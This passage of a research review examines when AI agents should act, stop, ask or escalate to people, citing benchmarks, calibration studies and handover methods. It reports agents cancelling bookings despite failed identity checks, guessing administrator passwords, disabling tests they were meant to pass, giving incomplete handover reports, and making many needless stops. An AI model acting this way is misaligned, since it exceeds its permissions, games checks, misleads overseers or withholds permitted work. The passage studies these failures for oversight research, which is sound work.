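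Searching before cancelling would have avoided this. If one departure in ten has no window seat and losing the flight carries a penalty of 50 for the user, cancelling first has an average penalty of 5. Asking the user before every cancellation has a penalty of 2, so Chow's rule, which compares only acting with asking, would have the agent ask. Searching adds almost no penalty. If the agent searches first and asks only when there is no seat, the average penalty falls to 0.20. Booking the new seat before cancelling the old one would be safer still, if the fare rules allow it.

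In one of the test's flight tasks, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, although they could have found the contradiction by reading the whole request. AT&T's telephone system also got its more accurate warning one exchange late, but there the delay mainly wasted time.

Liu and colleagues call this failure post-hoc abstention. It occurred in 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have stopped, and in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that would change something. In another 19.7% of runs, the agent went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but neither refused nor asked, so the user might not realise the task was unfinished.

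When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool's output, so the agent already had the information it needed. One request was to cancel a booking only if an identity check succeeded, and the check returned an error every time. Liu and colleagues describe the behaviour of seven models in detail, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did not cancel. GPT-5.5 tried the check five times, then cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the user's account instead of running the check and treated that as verification.

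### Default thresholds

An agent may act too readily because it overestimates its accuracy or because it gives little weight to errors. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) measured these two causes separately in eight models. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

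To measure how cheap errors seemed to a model, the researchers supplied a hint of known accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. By Chow's rule, a threshold of p is right if an error costs 1/(1 − p) times as much as an escalation:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
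|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

For the last two, the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini without changing its instructions, far fewer cases would reach its staff. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

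To estimate how accurate a model believed it was, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the hint. If the model then escalated 30% of cases, for example, the same share as when the hint was 85% accurate, they took its believed accuracy to be 85%. This assumes that removing the hint affects only the model's confidence. Average believed accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% believed and 78% actual, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

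Overconfident models did not necessarily act alone at lower confidence. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model but also among the readiest to escalate, so correcting only its confidence would make it escalate even more.

The researchers then tested remedies for an error that costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

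| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. The model then made the right choice in every case but one, which was exactly on the borderline, even though the film task was not in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The training had taught it the arithmetic of Chow's rule but not how to estimate its own chance of being right, which it would need for real tasks because they seldom come with a hint.

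### Asking for missing details

Asking a useful question is harder than choosing between two options, because the agent has to work out what it doesn't know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of those details.

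Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the details, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. It asked about only 14% of the missing details, compared with 61% for Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

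The drop makes the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also showed that models can learn to ask. After they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and databases.

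### Results for newer models

Later models do better, though not in every respect. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October on 60 new pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks. GPT-6 Astra got 70.0% of the pairs right, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.7% and Claude Opus 5 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come first in *AgentAbstain*, got only 35.0%, so the new tasks were harder for it than the earlier ones.

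The same work shows how much depends on an agent's harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools. With GPT-5.6 Luna, adding an instruction to abstain when necessary raised correct stops from 61.7% to 68.3%, but completed tasks fell from 68.3% to 63.3% and the share of pairs right fell from 48.3% to 46.7%. Luo and colleagues then repeatedly revised the harness in response to the agent's failures, adding steps such as comparing sources and checking permissions before consequential actions. Correct stops rose to 83.3%, completed tasks to 76.7% and the share of pairs right to 70.0%. The same harness raised the pair scores of 19 other models by 12.5 percentage points on average, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 80.0%. It also roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model.

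The highest scores so far come from a narrower test. In November, *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks with NFTs, which are digital records of ownership. In one task, a user wants to send Bob a token but keep the 50 dollars' worth of digital currency held in an account attached to it. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then send the token. If it is locked, the agent should stop, because sending the token would give Bob the money too. On 45 pairs of cases with the same instructions but one difference in the starting state, GPT-6.1 Sol got 42 pairs right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 37 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash got 30. Three models got at most two right.

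Asking remained harder than acting or stopping for most models. Ten of the 15 models got three or fewer of the ten artificial clarification tasks right, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 each got eight. This weakness may not show in an overall success rate. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of the 213 tasks overall, but on the 13 tasks where the agent should have asked, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on six.

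Recent models still answer without enough evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) let three Claude models reply that the data were insufficient. The models never gave this reply when the data were complete. When the researchers removed data, the models gave it in 57% of runs (59% for Opus 5.5) and chose an answer in the rest.

### A way to stop

Agents may carry on partly because their instructions don't present stopping as an acceptable result. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by giving eight models programming tasks that the researchers had deliberately blocked, for example by making the source files read-only. For each kind of block, they defined what an agent would have to observe to know that only outside help could remove it.

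When such help was necessary, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such unsafe request in 18.0% of these runs. Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence.

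The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Even before the tool was added, agents could stop honestly by reporting that they had not verified the result.

The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit 73 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent needlessly escalated a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry.

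A handover also has to be useful to the person who receives it. A language model judged 74% of the agents' reports sufficient for someone to act on at once. Nearly all the reports explained what was blocking the agent and what help it needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that the escalation form should ask explicitly what the agent has changed or tested.

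### Agents in everyday use

Data from deployed agents show how often they ask, but rarely whether they were right to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that other companies built on its models. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

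Experienced users let Claude Code run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervising by interruption works only if the user can step in before an irreversible action. Such actions made up 0.8% of about a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself classified the data, which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

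Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. In this mode, a separate classifier rather than the agent blocks risky actions, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue.

In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for merchants on Shopify, an online-shopping platform. A coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialised model. The specialised models often attempted requests they couldn't fulfil, so the researchers trained them to decline and give one of four reasons: the request was ambiguous, information was missing, the model lacked the capability, or the request belonged elsewhere. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question or send the request to another model. On 4,000 test requests, the share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

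In their training sample of 13,853 requests from real use, 1,086, or about 8%, were ones to decline. The true share may be higher, because several language models had to agree on the reason before a request counted. Either way, it is far below the 50% in paired tests, which makes needless stops more important in practice. Suppose 80 of 1,000 requests call for stopping, and two agents behave as they did in AgentAbstain with the ordinary prompt:

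| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 63 | 35 |
| Needless stops | 173 | 50 |
| Missed stops | 17 | 45 |

Nearly three-quarters of Opus's stops would be needless. If each stop carries a penalty of 2 and each missed stop a penalty of 50, Opus still has a much lower total than Gemini 3 Flash, about 1,300 compared with 2,400. Gemini 3 Flash has the lower total only if the penalty for a missed stop is less than about 11.

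## Confidence scores that trigger a handover during a task

The agents in those tests decided for themselves when to stop. A developer can instead compute a confidence score at every step and have the agent hand over to a person as soon as the score falls below a threshold. These are mostly the same scores used for single answers, such as token probabilities or a confidence percentage generated by the model. But an agent's steps depend on one another, so a score that is well calibrated for single steps can still be a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed.

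### From steps to the whole task

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.98^20, or 67%. If errors always occur together, for instance because an agent that misreads the request gets every step wrong, the chance is 98%. If no run contains more than one error, each step ruins a different 2% of runs, and the chance is 60%. In all three cases, a score of 0.98 on every step is perfectly calibrated. It is also above the 0.96 threshold from the earlier examples, so it never triggers a handover, even when 40% of tasks fail.

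Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They counted a step as correct if, according to the simulation's built-in planner, it took the agent no further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no error, but 62% of runs actually had none. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors therefore tended to occur in the same runs, and multiplying the accuracies underestimated the chance of a run without errors.

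Multiplying the agent's own confidence scores can overestimate the chance of an error-free run, because the scores are often too high to begin with. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions in chains of four, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. Even the correct probability of an error-free run can be lower than the probability of success, because agents can recover from some errors.

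### Stated confidence during long tasks

One way to avoid the multiplication is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. To evaluate such forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose a version of expected calibration error that compares the forecast at each step with the final outcome. If an agent forecasts 70%, 80% and 90% at three successive steps and then fails, the run counts as three overconfident forecasts.

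The study covered four models. Two were tested on HotpotQA, where the agent looks up articles to answer a question in at most six steps, and two on ALFWorld, where the limit is 50 steps. Each gap in the table is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Test and model | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
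| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were more overconfident late in the task, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. An average over all steps hides this. Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error was a moderate 0.125, because most checkpoints came early, when the forecasts were somewhat too low. Recalibrating on all steps cut the error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

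Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple model that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, the step number was much better than Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail (AUC 0.76 versus 0.53). Llama's forecasts had an AUC of 0.29, so runs with higher confidence were more likely to fail. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, and for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to be conclusive.

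The step number predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early. On the easiest type of task, agents took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest they took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 of 50 will probably fail, but the models' forecasts hardly reflected that. Easy calls to Microsoft's switchboard also finished first. An operator only needs a step counter to see this, so a more elaborate score is worth using only if it predicts failure better.

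A step counter warns late, however. The first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in the wrong action still averaged above 0.84. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the error, but it completed the task in at most one in ten. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps used to undo the error. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, which would explain part of the low rate.

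### Handing single steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested a handover triggered by token probabilities rather than by a forecast. Each step has four parts:

1. A small model reasons in writing about the situation.
2. In a separate call, it reads that reasoning and picks one of the available commands, such as opening a drawer.
3. The program calculates an uncertainty score from the token probabilities of the command.
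4. If the score is below a threshold, the program carries out the command. If not, it discards the command, and a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses one instead.

The small model then takes over again for the next step.

The separate calls matter because uncertainty is better measured on the command than on the reasoning. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as sensible or not. Three scores based on token probabilities had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the commands and 0.60 to 0.68 on the reasoning. Semantic entropy, which needs several samples, reached 0.67 on the commands. GPT-5.2 was one of the larger models in the main test, so these labels partly measure whether the small model agreed with its backup.

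They budgeted five handovers per task and chose the threshold that would trigger that many, given the small model's scores on 100 practice tasks. This requires a good ranking but not calibration. On 400 new ALFWorld tasks, there were 3.6 handovers per task. The planned and actual numbers can differ partly because each handover changes the situations the small model faces afterwards, causing a distribution shift.

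| Who chose the actions on ALFWorld | Tasks completed | Cost of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 |

The combination did as well as GPT-5.2 alone with about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 and at about a third of the cost. But most of the improvement didn't depend on the confidence score. Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps gave 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points, and the remaining 3.8 could be due to chance on 400 tasks. Stronger evidence for the score is that choosing steps by uncertainty beat choosing them at random for every pair of models and in both environments tested.

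The other environment was MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Qwen3-80B alone completed 85.5% of 200 tasks. It completed 95.0% when it called GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps, compared with 93.0% when it did so at random steps, even though the random version made more calls. GPT-5.2 alone completed 99.0%, so here the combination did not match it.

On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing run continues. They had motivated the method by the harm one early mistake can do, but a score that rises only after a mistake can't prevent it.

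*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) later ran ReDAct as a comparison method with two newer small models on three sets of tasks. ReDAct raised one model's success rate on ALFWorld from 52.5% to 69.4%. In the other five combinations of model and task set, results improved by less than two points or got worse.

### A belief that builds up

ReDAct evaluates each step separately, while Shaikh's formal model accumulates evidence about whether the agent will eventually succeed. It starts from the agent's usual success rate, say 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2. For each new signal, such as the entropy of the latest token, it multiplies the odds by the signal's frequency in successful runs divided by its frequency in failed runs. If a signal is twice as common in failed runs, the odds halve and the estimated chance of success falls to 0.43. A second such signal lowers it to 0.27.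 The ratios come from earlier runs with known results, so the method does not assume that high entropy means failure.

The stopping rule adds a term to the earlier threshold for a fallible reviewer, q − h/C, where q is the recipient's chance of being right, h the cost of a handover and C the cost of an error. If n steps are left and each costs k, the agent should hand over when its current belief b is so low that

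b < q − h/C + n × k/C.

The new term raises the threshold until the last step, because handing over also saves the remaining steps.

Like Horvitz and Paek's rule, this one ignores the option of handing over later. Shaikh's full rule works backwards from the last step and hands over only if that has a lower expected loss than taking one more step and then choosing again. In a simulation with 40 steps, q = 0.9, h = 0.15, C = 1 and k = 0.002, the simple rule's threshold was 0.83 at the first step, above the starting belief of 0.60, so it handed over 62% of the questions immediately. The full rule's threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. The full rule handed over 40% of the questions, and 96.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple rule.

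Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. This test used a constant threshold rather than the full rule, and the small model handed over partway through a single answer, not between an agent's actions. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the two models together solved 74.7%.

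Waiting for the small model to finish each answer before deciding whether to hand over used 43% more tokens for about the same accuracy. Shaikh reports that handing over early used no more tokens in total than the small model alone. But this comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters.

Early decisions also relied on weaker evidence. The belief's AUC was 0.51 at the start of an answer, no better than guessing, and 0.76 at the end. Handing over could not rescue every task either, because the larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed.

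### Before an irreversible step

Delaying a handover does little harm in Shaikh's model because an error has no effect until the agent delivers its answer. An agent with tools can do damage earlier. If it sends a payment at step 12 of 20, a rule that keeps the threshold near zero until step 20 will let the payment through at almost any confidence score. The threshold therefore has to rise before every irreversible action, as it does at the last step.

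Suppose an agent has a 7% chance of having the wrong payee, a wrong payment costs 50, and a check costs 2. A check before the payment prevents an average loss of 3.50, for a net saving of 1.50. If the check comes after the payment, and a reviewer can recover the money only 30% of the time, it prevents an average loss of 1.05, which is less than the check costs. The chance of an error is 7% in both cases, so a threshold on that chance alone would lead to the same decision in both.

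Users seem to make the same distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a general-purpose agent for several tasks and rated how much they wanted to approve its actions. The average rating was 4.65 for an email task, where they were uneasy about an action they could not undo, and 2.50 for a recommendation, which they could ignore. They also trusted the agent least on the email task. A developer could require approval for such actions whatever the confidence score, which would also catch errors made with high confidence.

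### Failures that can still be prevented

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision on how much a handover would improve the expected result, instead of on the risk of failure. If an agent has a 20% chance of success and a person would raise it to 90%, the handover gains 70 percentage points. If the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file, a handover may not improve the result.

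Ordinary logs record only what followed the agent's chosen action. To find out what would have happened otherwise, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs up to a given step and then tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of steps and quitting at 48%, and the two kinds of step were mixed across the whole range of scores. Recalibration can't separate them because it keeps the scores in the same order. In one comparison, it cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

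Training the score on a different target did help. With the same inputs and the same type of model, predicting the result of a handover instead of the agent's failure cut the average avoidable loss from 0.51 to 0.09. That comparison assumed an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over and finished the task:

| When the agent handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
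|---|---|---|
| When failure was likely | 48% | 37% |
| When a handover was likely to help | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The better rule completed more tasks with fewer handovers, but it scored only 0.03 points above quitting every task at the start. The researchers gave 1 point for success and 0 for quitting, and took away 1 for failure and small amounts for steps and handovers. The rule also helped little on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work.

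An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the agent either got a warning or had to undo its last action and try again. On HotpotQA, the best version of this intervention lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%. Two other models did slightly worse or about the same.

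Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, where the model Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. Intervening therefore helps only if more than 82% of tasks fail, which was the case here, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The same intervention would do harm to an agent that failed only half the time. A capable recipient would presumably rescue more tasks than a warning does and ruin fewer, but both rates still have to be measured.

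Knowing which runs will fail also isn't enough to know when to step in. Li and colleagues replayed 1,864 runs and tried four kinds of help at every step, including an action from a stronger model, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone apps, uncertainty scores identified failing runs with an AUC of up to 0.73, but they were almost useless for finding the best step within a failing run to offer help. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best score had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit.

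Their own method uses these outcomes to learn where help is likely to work, and limits the share of successful runs it interrupts. It improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 settings tested, by 7.8 points on average. But in half of those settings, it intervened only after the run was over, by rolling back to an earlier step, which is impossible once the agent has sent a real email.

### When a person takes over

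ReDAct, Shaikh's method and the live test by Zhang and colleagues all deferred to a stronger model, so their results don't show what would happen if the agent escalated to a person. Each handover to GPT-5.2 in the ALFWorld test cost about 0.6 cents. If a person paid $30 an hour spent two minutes on each handover, it would cost a dollar, about 170 times as much. ReDAct also returns control to the small model after every step, so the person would be interrupted an average of 3.6 times per task. Shaikh's method transfers the whole task once, which would avoid the repeated interruptions but leave the person to do the rest of the work.

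A model is normally available within seconds, but people may be busy, so the confidence threshold for handing over to them has to change with the length of the queue, as in Microsoft's transfer rule. The agent also has to pause without leaving the task in a bad state, for example with the old flight cancelled and no new one booked.

The person also has to understand a half-finished task. For each handover on ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 processed about 2,900 tokens of instructions and history, which a person would need several minutes to read. That history grows with every step, so taking over takes a person longer as the task goes on, whereas Shaikh's model treats h as fixed. His method passes on the partial reasoning, the record of tool calls and any evidence found. A person would probably do better with a short account of what the agent has changed and what remains to be done, which many of the escalation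 reports in the previous section lacked.

A person may know things that are not in the history, such as which of two customers the manager meant, and may have the authority to approve a payment. A stronger model would lack the same knowledge and authority, so its chance of success is a poor substitute for q in such cases.

There is little direct evidence on handovers to people. In robotics, a 2023 method called KnowNo asks a person for help when too many plans remain plausible, but Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that it assumes the person's answers are correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with real people, though on single questions rather than agent tasks. More than 420 online participants answered questions on general knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while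 the participants' majority answer was correct for 49.9%. Sending questions to people according to confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so handing over exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. Using confidence scores to choose which questions to hand over achieved almost none of that gain. On the questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%, so handing these over would have made the results worse. People reached 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at the questions the model got wrong. The participants were not specialists, and a company's own staff would probably do better on its own cases.

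Someone who takes over from an agent may also inherit its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's finished work was correct, with about five minutes per task. The interface used the agent's own reasoning to list which requirements had been met, so it also listed any that the agent wrongly counted as met. Someone who takes over halfway through a task has the same problem, and also has to decide which earlier steps to redo.

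An operator can measure the benefit of human handovers as Vasudev and colleagues propose, by running about 50 tasks with and without intervention and counting how many the intervention rescues and how many it ruins. Estimates from so few tasks will be rough. If the agent fails one task in five, the rescue rate is calculated from only ten failures.
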